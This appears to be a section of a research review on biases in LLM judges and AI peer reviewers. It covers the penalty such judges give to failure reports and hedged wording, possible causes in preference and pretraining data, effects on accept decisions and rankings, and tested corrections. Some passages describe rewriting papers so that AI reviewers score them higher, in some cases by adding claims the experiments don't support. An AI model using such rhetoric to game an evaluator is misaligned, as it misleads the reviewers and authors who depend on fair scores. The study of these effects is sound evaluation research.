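The judge scores all four papers higher than they deserve, so a study of leniency would find it too generous even to failure reports. But the judge ranks both failure reports last, even though one of them, A, is the best of the four papers.

Comparing two equally good papers, such as B and C, shows the penalty, because the 3 points of leniency cancel out and the 2.5-point gap remains. For the same reason, general leniency can't explain the result of the matched comparison in *LLM-REVal*.

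The judge's scores are 1.75 points too high on average, but subtracting that amount from every score (last column) doesn't remove the penalty either. With an acceptance threshold of 6, only method paper C now passes, although failure report A is the only paper that deserves to.

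## Possible causes in training data and training methods

Developers first train a language model to predict the next word in a large collection of text, a stage called pretraining. They then fine-tune it on example answers and usually train it further on preferences between pairs of answers. A judge's bias could begin at any of these stages. Experiments link preference data to some biases, such as a preference for lists, and show that pretraining can also have a lasting effect. The lower scores that judges give papers about failures remain unexplained.

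### Human ratings

People who compare two answers may choose the one that sounds more confident, looks better organised or agrees with them, especially if they can't check the facts. A reward model trained on such choices will score those features highly, and a chatbot trained with that reward model may apply the same preferences when it works as a judge. If this explanation is right, a bias should appear or grow during preference training, and it should favour the same features that people chose.

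In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) tested five features of answers: length, lists, jargon, vagueness and excessive agreement with the user. For each feature, they had a language model rewrite answers to 100 questions to exaggerate that feature. They used Reber and colleagues' double rewriting to cancel out any other changes the model made. Three people judged each pair of answers. Four reward models, all trained on the same collection of preferences, and three LLM judges from 2024 and 2025 then evaluated the pairs.

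The researchers also counted the features in 2,500 pairs from the reward models' training data. When only one answer in a pair had a list, that answer was preferred 65.5% of the time. The figure for jargon was 54.4%. In the test, the reward models' choices differed from the human majority's in about 15% of pairs for lists, but in more than half for jargon and vagueness.

Bharadwaj and colleagues conclude that reward models amplify small imbalances in their training data. But their test counts how often a reward model prefers a version, not by how much, so a high rate doesn't establish amplification. Reward models usually turn scores into preferences with this formula:

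P(answer 1 is preferred) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score 1 − score 2))

To reproduce a 54.4% preference for jargon, a reward model only has to add ln(0.544 / 0.456) ≈ 0.18 to the score of the answer that contains it. This bonus decides which of two otherwise equal answers scores higher, so a reward model could score jargon higher in nearly all such pairs without exaggerating the imbalance in its data.

Changing the training data gives more direct evidence of cause. When the researchers trained the reward models further on pairs in which the answer with the exaggerated feature was rejected, the average gap between the models' and people's preference rates fell from 20.5 to 10.0 percentage points. Preference data can therefore shift these biases, although this result doesn't prove that the original data created them.

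Peng, Jing and colleagues (2026), in *Not X, but When*, found a similar preference for one phrase, the Mandarin equivalent of "not X, but Y". Chatbots often use it when nobody has suggested X, for example by saying that a computer's bottleneck is not the processor but the disk. Where the contrast was unnecessary, three of five reward models still preferred this order to "Y, not X" in 68% to 77% of comparisons, excluding ties. One of the other two preferred the reverse. Whether or not the context called for a contrast, Claude Sonnet 5.5 also favoured "not X, but Y", and GPT-6.1 Sol favoured it very slightly. In two public collections of preference data, the phrase was 14.7% and 26.5% more common in preferred answers than in rejected ones.

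Such imbalances can also come from language models, which supplied many of the labels in these collections. A preference can therefore pass from one model to another even if no person shares it.

### Positive words and sensitive subjects

Preference training could also cause an aversion to critical content. In *LLM-REVal*, Li and colleagues speculate that alignment training lowers the scores models give to papers that focus on limitations. A simple version of this idea is that reward models learn to give pleasant words higher scores, whatever the question.

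Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, found evidence against this version. They had ten reward models score every possible one-token reply to a question. A token is a word or part of a word, and each model had about 128,000 or 256,000 of them. For a question about the greatest thing ever, one model gave its highest scores to variants of "love", "wonder" and "hope". For a question about the worst thing ever, negative words scored higher than positive ones. The scores therefore depended on the question.

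Two other results are more consistent with an aversion. Christian and colleagues searched for the two- and three-token replies that one small reward model scored highest. The best replies to a question about the worst thing, which included "regret" and "despair", scored 3.4 and 4.6, while the best replies about the greatest thing scored 9.0 and 9.4. They suggest that the reward model may avoid negative sentiment even where it is appropriate. However, reward models learn from comparisons between answers to the same question, so their scores for different questions aren't strictly comparable.

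The researchers also compared the reward models' rankings of more than 7,000 people, things and concepts with votes on a public website. "Black people" ranked about 200th among the site's users but about 6,600th on average among the reward models. One possible reason is that training against harmful output lowers the score of any phrase that often appears in offensive text, even when its use is harmless. If this also happened with whole documents, a paper on discrimination could score lower because of its subject. But a paper provides much more context than a bare phrase, so the effect might disappear.

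### Familiar wording

A judge may also favour text that it finds probable. A language model gives each word a probability (p) based on the words before it, and perplexity measures how improbable a text of n words is overall:

perplexity = (1/p₁ × 1/p₂ × … × 1/pₙ)^(1/n)

If a model gives the three words of "The dog barked" probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, the perplexity is (2 × 4 × 8)^(1/3) = 4, the same as if each word were one of four equally likely choices. Replacing "barked" with "yodelled", which has a probability of 1/8,000, raises the perplexity to (2 × 4 × 8,000)^(1/3) = 40.

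If familiarity affects a model's scores, the model should give the higher score to whichever of two texts with the same content has lower perplexity. This could explain self-preference, because a model usually assigns high probability to its own text. It also fits the penalty for heavy hedging, because the cautious papers in the experiment by Macharla Vasu and colleagues were much further from ordinary wording than the confident ones.

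The one-token replies provide some evidence that familiarity raises scores. Christian and colleagues found that more common words scored significantly higher in seven to ten of the ten reward models, depending on the question. Positive words are more common in English, so the researchers adjusted for sentiment. After this adjustment, the effect remained significant in eight models for the "worst thing" question, but in only five for "greatest" and two for "best". Some of the apparent effect of familiarity was therefore a preference for positive words. Word frequency is also only a rough substitute for perplexity, since a common word can be a very improbable answer.

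Other results point the opposite way. The evaluators that Zhou and colleagues tested scored less probable text more generously, and random variable names usually made the judges that Moon and colleagues tested more lenient. A preference for familiar text therefore can't be a general rule, although familiarity might still raise scores among fluent texts in one language.

A reward model's preferences can come from pretraining as well as from the ratings it is trained on. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) compared reward models trained from two base models, Llama and Gemma, with identical preference data and settings. The Llama version gave relatively high scores to words about individual achievement, such as "success", and the Gemma version to words about relationships, such as "love". With about 77,000 preference pairs, the gap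 narrowed early in training and then stabilised without closing. Roughly 100,000 pairs were needed to offset the difference, and a gap between these models and a third, Qwen, still remained. The same contrast between Llama and Gemma appeared in the probabilities that the pretrained models gave to these words. The experiment tested values in one-word replies, not wording in longer texts.

Researchers can't separate familiarity from ratings just by measuring perplexity with the finished judge, because preference training changes what a model finds probable. In the standard theory, which Christian and colleagues set out, the relationship is:

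log P_after(answer) = log P_before(answer) + β × reward(answer) − constant

Here β sets how strongly training follows the reward, and the constant is the same for all answers to one question. Training makes highly rewarded wording more probable, so a judge that favours low-perplexity text may be favouring the wording its training rewarded. Measuring perplexity with the pretrained version of the same model would avoid this problem.

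### The published record

Journals publish mostly positive results, so a model trained on the scientific literature may treat success as a sign of quality. Lee cites an analysis of more than 4,600 papers from many disciplines, in which the share reporting positive results peaked at 88.6% in 2005. Lee also cites a study that found positive results in 96% of ordinary psychology papers but 44% of registered reports, which journals agree to publish whatever the outcome.

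These figures show a bias in what researchers publish, but its effect on AI reviewers has only been argued, not shown by experiment. The argument is also incomplete, because if nearly all published papers report success, success doesn't distinguish the better ones from the worse ones. A model would need other evidence, such as reviews or rejected papers, to learn that failure means poor quality. It could instead learn that papers normally report success and mark down a report of failure as unusual, which would be a special case of preferring the familiar.

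Publication bias is a better explanation for low scores on null results than for low scores on papers that focus on limitations, because exposing a flaw in a popular model can count as a positive result.

Lee proposes two experiments. In the first, language models would estimate how likely each of 200 to 500 completed clinical trials was to succeed, using only information available when the trial began. Lee expects them to overestimate the chances of the trials that failed. The second would test whether records of earlier failures improve the estimates.

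The main metric in both, the area under the ROC curve, measures how well a model ranks successful trials above failed ones. It wouldn't detect uniform optimism, since raising every estimate equally leaves the ranking unchanged. Comparing the average estimate with the actual success rate would be a better test, using trials that finished after the models were trained so that the models can't remember the results. Even clear optimism wouldn't show that AI reviewers undervalue failure reports, because a reviewer doesn't have to predict a result that is already in the paper.

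### Wording as a sign of quality

Some wording may really accompany better work. Suppose half of all papers are good, and that 60% of good papers and 40% of weak ones use confident wording. A confident paper then has a 60% chance of being good (0.30 / 0.50). A judge that can't check the experiments would make fewer mistakes by using this cue than by ignoring it. It would still be unfair to a careful author who hedges, and the cue becomes useless when a researcher adds the hedges at random. (The percentages are invented.)

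A judge that used wording in this way should rely on it less when given better evidence of quality. The job application experiment by Pagan and colleagues fits this, since differences between cover letters had less effect once evaluators also saw the CV. The tests with factual questions don't, because most judges marked down correct answers that expressed doubt even when they were given the correct answer.

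Abstract length is another problem for this explanation. In Kousha and Thelwall's study, ChatGPT tended to favour longer abstracts, while experts more often gave them lower scores. If the expert scores are a fair measure of quality, length was often a misleading cue. Length may still be a useful cue for chatbot answers, since longer ones can be more complete, and a judge model could apply the same preference to abstracts.

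The results on jargon are easier to explain by a real correlation between jargon and answer quality. Answers with jargon won slightly more often than they lost in the preference data, but Bharadwaj and colleagues found that people favoured jargon less when rewriting isolated it from other features. Reward models may have learned to reward jargon itself because it accompanied better answers in the training data. People favoured lists more when rewriting isolated them, so they probably like the format itself. However, the preference data and the judgments of rewritten answers came from different raters and questions, which could also explain these changes.

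### Comparisons that could separate the explanations

The four explanations predict different results when researchers change the judge's training or the evidence it receives.

| Comparison | Result that would support an explanation |
|---|---|
| The same judge before and after preference training | The bias appears or grows afterwards (ratings) |
| Rewrites with equal hedging and formatting but different perplexity under the pretrained model | The more probable version scores higher (familiarity) |
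| The same judge with and without extra training on sound failure reports | The extra training raises scores for new failure reports (published record) |
| The same text with and without direct evidence of its quality | The evidence reduces the effect of wording (real correlation) |

The first comparison is difficult because a pretrained model may not follow an instruction to score a paper. Researchers could instead compare the probabilities it gives to "good" and "poor" as the next word after the paper. They would also need to test the model between fine-tuning and preference training, because either stage could introduce a bias.

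Peng and colleagues similarly compared the writing of 12 versions of open models from different training stages. "Not X, but Y" became more frequent after fine-tuning in all five model families. It increased again after preference training in the two families with a version from that stage. Preference training is therefore unlikely to be the only source. The evidence is observational, because the researchers didn't train the models. Ten of the 12 versions used the phrase less often than people did, so these increases don't explain why commercial chatbots overuse it.

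In *Does a model's character affect how it judges other models?* (Garg, 2026), language models trained to have different characters judged the same stories. A judge's character affected its scores, but judges only slightly favoured stories by models that shared their character or model family. This is some evidence against a strong effect of familiarity, assuming that a judge finds text from its own family more probable.

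A shift in scores could mean only that some characters are stricter than others. To show that character training changes how judges respond to wording, researchers would have to give each judge two differently worded versions of the same story and compare the gap between the two scores across judges.

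## Effects on accept decisions, rankings and reliability

A biased score does harm when someone uses it to accept a paper, rank chatbots or train a model. A shift of a few tenths of a point can change many of these outcomes, and repeating the review doesn't remove the bias. AI reviews can still be useful, and human reviewers also have language biases.

### Reliability and validity

A judge is reliable if it gives the same text the same score each time, and valid if that score is correct under the stated criteria.

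AI reviewers do not always give the same paper the same score. *56.5% Score Drift* (Voss, 2026) describes a University of Auckland study of nearly 14,000 AI reviews of ICLR papers. GPT-6 Sol, the most consistent model, gave identical scores in ten repeated reviews for 56.5% of papers. This is a strict standard, since a model that gave a paper its usual score 94.5% of the time would meet it for about 57% of papers.

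Human reviewing is also unreliable. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (Baumann, Pei and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments at the NeurIPS conference which suggest that different reviewers would have rejected about half of the accepted papers.

Averaging repeated reviews makes a judge more reliable but no more valid. If single reviews have a standard deviation of s and a bias of b, the typical error of the average of n reviews is

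typical error = √(b² + s²/n)

Only the random part shrinks as n grows. Suppose that s is 0.5 and that a paper's wording lowers its score by 0.4 points. These sizes are realistic, since GPT-5.5's repeated scores had a standard deviation of 0.48, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored cautious versions of papers 0.41 points below confident ones.

| Reviews averaged | Random error | Wording effect | Typical total error |
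|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.64 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.47 |
| 25 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.41 |
| 100 | 0.05 | 0.40 | 0.40 |

Averaging reviews can even make decisions less fair, because it reduces the noise that sometimes lifts an unfairly penalized paper above the acceptance threshold. Suppose two papers both deserve 6.2, the threshold is 6, and one of them loses 0.4 points for hedging. With a single review, the hedged paper passes 34% of the time and the other 66%. With 25 reviews, these rates are 2% and 98%.

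Using several models helps only if their biases differ. All six AI reviewers in the experiment by Macharla Vasu and colleagues scored confident versions higher, by 0.14 to 0.78 points. A panel of all six would still score the confident versions 0.4 points higher on average.

### When a small shift matters

The effect of a shift on acceptance depends on how many papers have scores near the threshold. In the revised version of *LLM-REVal*, Li and colleagues repeated their comparison of human and machine papers with newer reviewers:

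| AI reviewer | Lead of machine papers in average score | Human papers accepted | Machine papers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.33 | 47% | 56% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.17 | 49% | 71% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.14 | 47% | 71% |

Gemini had the smallest gap in average score but the largest gap in acceptance rate, 24 percentage points. The papers differed in content as well as wording, so these figures don't measure a wording bias, but they show that an average score gap poorly predicts the effect on decisions. Gemma 3, by contrast, strongly preferred confident wording, but this hardly ever changed its decisions because its scores were far above the threshold.

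When a conference accepts a fixed share of papers, a small difference in score can make a large difference to the chance of acceptance. ICLR accepted 27.4% of its valid submissions for 2026. If a conference accepted the top 27.4% by score, and scores followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of one point, a typical author who lost 0.4 points for hedging would have a 16% chance of acceptance instead of 27.4%. The harm arises because some authors hedge more than others. If all authors hedged equally, the conference could lower its threshold and nobody would lose.

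A judge's preferences can also change close rankings. Suppose two chatbots are equally good, but the judge's preference for formatting adds 0.2 to the log-odds that one of them wins. That chatbot will win about 55% of comparisons. After 100 comparisons, its lead could easily be due to chance. After 1,000, the lead would be about three standard errors, and the ranking would show a statistically significant difference between two equally good chatbots.

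A judge's wording preferences affect selection more when the candidates are of similar quality. For example, a developer might generate 16 drafts and keep the one with the highest score. If the standard deviation is 0.3 points for the drafts' quality and 0.4 points for the effect of their wording on the judge's scores, the winner will score about 0.9 points above the average draft, but only about 0.3 points of that will come from higher quality.

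Training can magnify a bias further. In the standard theory of preference training, a bonus of r points makes the rewarded wording e^(β × r) times as likely as before, relative to an equally good alternative. The preference data that Bharadwaj and colleagues examined implied a bonus of about 0.18 for jargon. If β is 10, jargon becomes about six times as likely as before, relative to plain wording.

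### Agreement with human reviewers

Developers often check an LLM judge by comparing its scores with people's, but high agreement doesn't rule out bias. A bias in the judge can leave the correlation almost unchanged, and may even raise it if people share the bias. Suppose papers' merit has a standard deviation of 1, human scores equal merit plus random error with a standard deviation of 1, and the judge's scores equal merit plus random error with a standard deviation of 0.5. The correlation between human and judge scores will be 0.63. If the judge then deducts 0.4 points from a random half of the papers, the correlation falls only to 0.62. If people deduct the same 0.4 points from the same papers, it rises to 0.64.

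*LLM-REVal* also found that models can agree closely with human judgments while favoring certain wording or content. GPT-5.5 matched ICLR's decisions on 80% of 100 human papers, and its scores had a 0.53 correlation with human scores, but it was one of the models that scored limitation-oriented papers lower than their matched controls. Claude Sonnet 4.6 also agreed closely with people and strongly preferred confident wording.

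### Revision guided by AI reviews

Li and colleagues also report a benefit of AI reviewing. They had a language model use the AI reviews to revise papers that scored below 6. The table shows the average scores before and after the first revision.

| AI reviewer | Human papers | Machine papers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 4.99 → 5.29 | 5.37 → 5.80 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 5.21 → 5.47 | 5.73 → 6.00 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 5.77 → 6.04 | 5.65 → 5.92 |

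To see whether the papers had really improved, the researchers compared 22 originals with their revisions. GPT-5 picked out complaints that appeared in the reviews of the original but not in those of the revision. Rewriting could not resolve 56 of these, such as requests for a new baseline. Two annotators checked the other 174 and found that the revisions had addressed 81 of them (47%).

Of the 230 complaints that disappeared after the revision, 56 could not be fixed by rewriting. The revision addressed 81 of the other 174 (47%), which Li and colleagues consider consistent with the higher scores. But 149 complaints, including 93 that rewriting could have fixed, disappeared without being addressed. AI reviewers evidently raise partly different complaints each time, so a missing complaint is weak evidence of a better paper. The 47% also excludes every complaint that the reviewers repeated,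 so it overstates the share of all fixable problems that the revision solved.

Some of the rise in scores is probably due to chance, since the researchers chose these papers for their low scores, but chance is unlikely to explain it all. GPT-5.5 gave the selected human papers an average of 4.99 and all 100 human papers 5.44. For chance to produce the full rise of 0.30, about two-thirds of the variation in GPT-5.5's scores would have to be noise, which is a lot when each is an average of seven scores. Gemini's figures are puzzling because it gave the selected papers a higher average (5.77) than all human papers (5.65).

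Better wording could explain much of the rest. In the first version of *LLM-REVal*, polishing without guidance from reviews raised scores by 0.25 points, about as much as most of the gains here. The comparison is rough because the papers, and perhaps the reviewers, were different.

The 81 solved problems show that some of the gain reflects quality, but nobody knows how much. To find out, researchers would need to have the AI reviewers score the original, a polished version and the guided revision of each paper, and have experts choose the best without knowing which version was which.

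### How widely conferences use AI reviews

For its 2026 conference, AAAI gave each of the 22,977 papers in full review a clearly labelled AI review in addition to at least two human reviews. The AI reviews had no scores but could still affect decisions, because senior committee members could use them when deciding which papers went on to the next phase. Biswas and colleagues report that 13.8% of the reviewers and committee members who answered a survey said the AI review had changed their evaluation or interpretation of the paper, while 55.6% said it had not. Participation was voluntary, so these shares may not be typical.

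At ICLR, the use of AI was mostly unofficial. The conference received 76,139 reviews from 18,054 reviewers for 2026. The organisers ran two AI detectors on every review and told area chairs which ones both detectors had flagged as entirely machine-written. They have not published the number of flagged reviews.

The usual estimate of the share of ICLR reviews written by AI comes from *Pangram Predicts 21% of ICLR Reviews are AI-Generated* (Emi, 2025). Software from Pangram, which sells AI detectors, classified 15,899 reviews (21%) as fully AI-generated and detected some AI involvement in more than half. It classified none of the human-written ICLR reviews from 2022 as fully AI-generated, which suggests few false alarms but doesn't show how many AI reviews it missed.

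Reviews with more AI involvement had higher scores, which fits the leniency of many LLM judges. Papers with more AI text received lower scores, the opposite of the result in *LLM-REVal*. Emi suggests that authors who rely heavily on AI may do weaker research, and most of the reviewers' judgments were presumably still human.

Rules against AI use are hard to enforce. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Dudík, 2026) reports an experiment in which the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) randomly assigned some reviewers to a ban on language models and others to a policy that allowed limited help. In an anonymous survey afterwards, 22.5% of reviewers under the ban admitted using a language model, and 36.5% of those under the permissive policy admitted a use it didn't allow.

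The policy had almost no effect on scores or final decisions. This is reassuring about limited assistance, but it is weak evidence about wording bias, because widespread violations made the two groups more alike. A wording bias would also raise some papers' scores and lower others', so the average could stay the same.

### AI reviews compared with those of paid experts

The best evidence in favour of AI reviewers comes from King and Worthington. They used 134 human reviews of 124 manuscripts from rapidPeer, a Harvard service that pays outside experts to help authors improve a paper before submitting it to a journal. Of the 74 authors who replied to a survey, 88% rated their review as high or very high quality. Claude Opus 4.8 then reviewed the same manuscripts.

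In *AI-written peer reviews outscored top human experts in blind comparisons* (Dolan, 2026), another language model, GPT-5.5, did most of the judging. It compared each pair of AI and human reviews in both orders, and a review won only if GPT-5.5 preferred it both times. The AI review ranked higher in 87% to 100% of pairs, depending on the aspect being judged. For the overall ranking, GPT-5.5 saw only the two reviews, so it couldn't check them against the manuscript. When it also saw the manuscript, it still preferred the AI review in at least 132 of the 134 pairs.

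In *AI Reviews Might Beat Human Peer Reviews* (Turner, 2026), three former editors of leading journals also judged ten randomly chosen pairs of reviews, without knowing that AI had written one review in each pair. They chose the AI review in 26 of 30 judgments. Because the editors all judged the same ten pairs, their votes carry less information than votes on 30 different pairs would. They are still important evidence, since they don't depend on a language model's preferences.

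A preference for machine-written style is unlikely to explain the result. The AI reviews kept their lead after King and Worthington had the human reviews rewritten in the AI's style, and when they compared only reviews of similar length. The AI reviews also contained about a third as many incorrect claims about the manuscripts as the human reviews.

*Gary King is Wrong About Peer-Review* (Erz, 2026) collects several criticisms. The manuscripts were nearly all quantitative, a language model had generated the list of aspects for comparison, and the editors may not have been experts on the papers' subjects. The use of a generated list doesn't affect the overall rankings much, but a lack of subject expertise could, because an editor from another field may not notice that a fluent comment is wrong. Erz still considers language models excellent at reviewing papers.

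King and Worthington's result is about comments, not scores, so it doesn't rule out a wording bias. The reviewers' instructions were to help the author and not to focus on whether the paper was good enough for a particular journal.

### Predicting acceptance and publication

*How Well Do LLMs Perform in Peer Review?* (Lu, Luo and Yu, 2026) compares GPT-4o's scores for 276 papers from leading finance meetings in 2024 with where the papers were later published. GPT-4o's training data ended before the meetings, so it couldn't have learned these outcomes. Papers with an overall score one standard deviation higher were 44% more likely to appear in one of the top three finance journals within two years, an increase of 2.9 percentage points from a base of 6.5%.

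GPT-4o's scores for correctness and clear writing predicted publication, but its scores for originality and significance did not. The researchers found the same pattern with GPT-5 and with 41 accounting papers. They conclude that language models can assess the correctness of research but not its importance.

The evidence for the second half of that conclusion is weak. Only about 18 of the 276 papers (6.5%) reached a top journal, so the study could easily have missed a modest effect of originality. The meetings' organisers also presumably chose papers partly for their importance, which leaves less variation for a model to detect.

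The exposition result also shows how a preference for wording can improve predictions. If editors like clear writing, or if better researchers write more clearly, a model that rewards clarity will predict publication even where it can't judge the science. Lu and colleagues didn't vary the wording of the papers, so part of the correctness score may reflect confident writing too.

Baumann and colleagues found that human scores were more informative than AI scores about which papers were accepted. They studied 8,015 ICLR papers that each had at least one human review and at least one review that Pangram classified as AI-generated. In random pairs of one accepted and one rejected paper, the accepted paper had the higher average human score 82% of the time and the higher average AI score 71% of the time.

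This comparison is somewhat unfair to the AI reviews. ICLR papers had about four reviews each, mostly written by humans, so the human average usually combined more scores and was less noisy. Area chairs also used the reviews to make decisions and knew which ones the detectors had flagged. If they gave those reviews less weight, the AI scores would predict decisions poorly even if the scores were accurate.

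Baumann and colleagues argue that today's AI systems should not write paper reviews. They point out that human reviewers make different mistakes from one another, so combining several reviews cancels some of the error, whereas language models trained on similar data share mistakes. In their test on 60 ICLR papers, AI scores correlated with one another at 0.49 but with human scores at only 0.15. These figures don't measure shared error directly, because some of the agreement between models may reflect the papers' real merit, and noise in human scores lowers any correlation with them.

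The researchers also had language models rewrite each of the 60 papers after seeing an AI review of it. The rewriting cost about 25 cents per paper and raised scores by 0.45 points on average. Because they chose the papers at random, regression to the mean can't explain the gain. The rewrites contained more emphatic words but also more hedges, so scores can rise even when hedging increases. Some rewrites also added interpretations that the experiments didn't support, so the gain came from more than wording.

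Baumann and colleagues answer the objection that people are biased too by arguing that no one can measure whether people or models are less biased, because there is no agreed measure of a paper's true quality. This is true of overall quality, but rewriting experiments can still measure a preference for wording in both people and models.

### Language biases of human reviewers

There is some evidence that people judge research partly by its wording. In *Preliminary Evidence of Linguistic Bias in Academic Reviewing*, Politzer-Ahles and colleagues (2020) asked researchers to rate the scientific quality of abstracts with the same content. Versions that departed from standard academic English tended to receive lower ratings, though this evidence is preliminary. Saposnik and colleagues (2014) linked better English to a higher chance of acceptance at the medical journal *Stroke*. Their study is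 observational, so differences in the research itself could explain part of that link.

AI reviewers may be fairer than human reviewers to papers written in non-native-like English. In the experiment by Macharla Vasu and colleagues, such English made almost no difference to the AI reviewers' overall ratings. But the papers in that experiment were grammatically correct, so the results aren't directly comparable with studies of human reviewers.

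If most people on a review panel prefer standard academic English, averaging their scores will leave that preference in place, just as it does with a panel of language models. Human panels have an advantage only for biases that differ from one reviewer to the next.

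## Corrections and how well they work

People using a language model as a judge can try to correct a bias by changing the judge's prompt, the text it reads, the scores it returns, the number of judges or the judge itself. Most of these corrections have helped in at least one test, but none works for every bias and every judge. A correction can bring a judge's verdicts closer to people's without making the judge less sensitive to wording.

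### Changing the prompt

Soumik compared nine strategies, including a plain prompt as the baseline, on the same five judges as in the tests of length and markdown. In the combined strategy, the judge scores both answers from 1 to 5 on five criteria (accuracy, relevance, completeness, clarity and depth of reasoning), reasons step by step and then gives a verdict. The judge does this twice, with the answers in opposite orders. If the two verdicts agree, that verdict stands; otherwise the result is a tie.

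The table shows how often the judges agreed with human verdicts on 400 pairs of chatbot answers.

| Judge | Plain prompt | Criteria | Step-by-step reasoning | Swapped order | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 58.0% | 60.0% | 65.2% | 58.8% | 69.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63.5% | 65.5% | 65.5% | 68.2% | 71.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 65.0% | 67.2% | 66.0% | 68.0% | 69.5% |
| GPT-4o | 65.0% | 64.0% | 65.4% | 66.5% | 65.7% |
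| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.0% | 66.0% | 66.2% | 66.7% | 65.5% |

The combined strategy gained 11.5 percentage points for Claude Sonnet 4 and 7.5 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Both gains remained significant after Soumik adjusted for the number of comparisons, but Llama's 4.5-point gain did not. The best gains for GPT-4o (1.5 points) and Gemini 2.5 Pro (0.7) came from swapping the order alone and were not significant. With 400 pairs, the experiment could reliably detect only gains of about four or five points or more.

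Some of the improvement may come from models calling more pairs ties. People called 24% of the pairs ties, while Gemini 2.5 Flash called 4% ties under the plain prompt and 16% under the combined one. This can't explain Claude's gain, because Claude's share of ties fell from 24% to 12%. LLMBar is a set of pairs in which one answer is clearly better but the other looks attractive, so a tie is always wrong. Swapping the order lowered GPT-4o's agreement on LLMBar from 73.4% to 62.3%, and the combined strategy lowered Llama's from 66.5% to 53.5%.

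Higher agreement did not mean less bias. Under the combined strategy, Claude's preference for markdown rose slightly, from +0.68 to +0.73, and four of the five judges shifted towards preferring longer answers. GPT-4o's length score, for example, rose from −0.04 to +0.28. Step-by-step reasoning alone did more to reduce the preference for markdown, which fell from +0.68 to +0.49 for Claude and from +0.76 to +0.60 for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

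Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026), in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, tested ten models as judges, varying the prompt's level of detail and the rating scale. In one task, the judges rated how positive or toxic short sentences were, and in the other they compared answers to very hard questions with the correct answers. The ratings were usually close to people's, with an average deviation of 0.11 points on a scale from 1 to 7. But changing the scale alone shifted a judge's average toxicity rating by up to 0.93 points. Most of this shift came from a scale of −3 to 3, probably because the judges treated zero as "neutral" rather than moderately toxic.

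More detailed prompts made judges stricter. With the shortest prompts, 81.3% of the errors in the second task were wrong answers that the judges accepted, compared with 52.4% for the longest. Overall accuracy barely changed, so the detailed prompts mostly replaced one type of error with another.

Stricter instructions don't remove a preference for wording. In *How Can Rhetoric Reward-Hack AI Reviewers?*, a prompt that told reviewers not to reward presentation lowered scores generally but left the score gaps between differently worded versions as large as before.

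### Reconsidering a verdict

Another approach is to have a separate model check a judge's finished verdicts for bias. In *Any Large Language Model Can Be a Reliable Judge*, Yang, Bao and colleagues (2025) trained such a model, the reasoning-based bias detector. They altered answers to induce mistakes. If a judge was right about the original answers but wrong about the altered ones, they labelled the second verdict biased. A larger model then wrote an explanation for each label, and they trained the detector on about 1,670 of these explanations. When the detector flags a verdict, the judge reads the detector's explanation and decides again.

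The detector covers position, length, claims about majority opinion, and sentiment. In the sentiment test, the correct answer to a science question had a sad or frustrated tone and the wrong ones sounded cheerful. The detector's 8-billion-parameter version raised the average accuracy of eight judges by 8.5 percentage points in this test and by 37.2 points in the length test. The length test was extreme, because the correct answer was a bare number and the wrong one was a worked solution averaging roughly 100 words. The detector's explanations also compare the answers, so part of the gain may come from help with the question itself.

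*The Judge Can Debias Itself* (Yin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared this detector with two simpler methods on three newer judges: Claude Opus 4.6, gpt-oss-120b and Gemma 4 26B. One method warns the judge about a named bias in advance. The other asks the judge to criticise its own verdict for that bias and then reconsider. The table gives average accuracy across the three judges.

| What made the wrong answer attractive | Plain prompt | Warning | Detector | Self-criticism |
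|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greater length | 88.5% | 88.3% | 94.8% | 95.3% |
| Cheerful tone | 83.8% | 86.0% | 86.0% | 87.2% |
| Invented citations | 67.0% | 82.7% | 73.5% | 77.5% |
| Confident wording | 94.7% | 97.1% | 94.0% | 97.3% |
| Elaborate formatting | 94.7% | 94.1% | 92.5% | 97.1% |

The detector wasn't trained on the last three biases, and it reduced accuracy in five of the nine tests of them. It also made all three judges less consistent when the order of the answers was swapped, even though it had been trained on position bias. Self-criticism was more reliable, improving 20 of 21 results. For most biases, it worked nearly as well when the prompt to Claude mentioned only "any systematic bias", which is useful when the bias isn't known in advance.

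In every row of the table, the attractive feature belonged to the wrong answer, so a judge that had only learned to distrust confident or well-formatted answers would score perfectly. Yang and colleagues showed that this can happen with a version of their detector trained on labels without explanations. It did well on the original test, but its accuracy fell to zero when they reversed the length test so that the longer answer was always correct. The version trained on explanations remained accurate.

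### Putting every text into one style

If a judge reacts to style, an evaluator could rewrite all entries in the same style before judging. For formatting, a program can remove headings and bold type without changing the words. Changing other features requires a language model.

In *Same Facts, Different Remedy*, Priest (2026) tested this on decisions about consumer complaints. Language models rewrote real complaints about US financial companies in 36 styles, imitating writers who differed in age, location, education and social status. GPT-4o-mini and the decision model Jev then chose between no action (0), a non-monetary remedy (1) and money (2). The table shows some of the average gaps before and after GPT-4o-mini rewrote every version of 500 complaints in one plain, polite style.

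| Decision system | Gap | As written | One style |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | College minus high school | +0.031 | +0.002 |
| GPT-4o-mini | High minus low social status | +0.024 | +0.003 |
| Jev | Old minus young | +0.015 | −0.012 |
| Jev | College minus high school | +0.008 | −0.007 |

Rewriting the complaints in one style almost closed GPT-4o-mini's gaps but reversed two of Jev's. It also did not make decisions on individual complaints noticeably more stable. The average difference between GPT-4o-mini's decisions on two versions of a complaint was 0.147 before rewriting and 0.138 after, a drop that could be due to chance. The rewriting gave each complaint new wording, which could still affect the decision. Both systems responded to real changes in the facts about as much as before.

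A common style is the rewriting model's own style, so it isn't neutral. *Voice Under Revision* (2026) found that when models were asked only to rewrite personal narratives, they changed all 13 measured features in the same direction as when asked to improve them, and by about as much. Traces of the original style can also survive standardisation. In Priest's experiment, the imitated writer's background explained 72% of the variation in vocabulary between versions of a complaint before standardisation and 32% afterwards.

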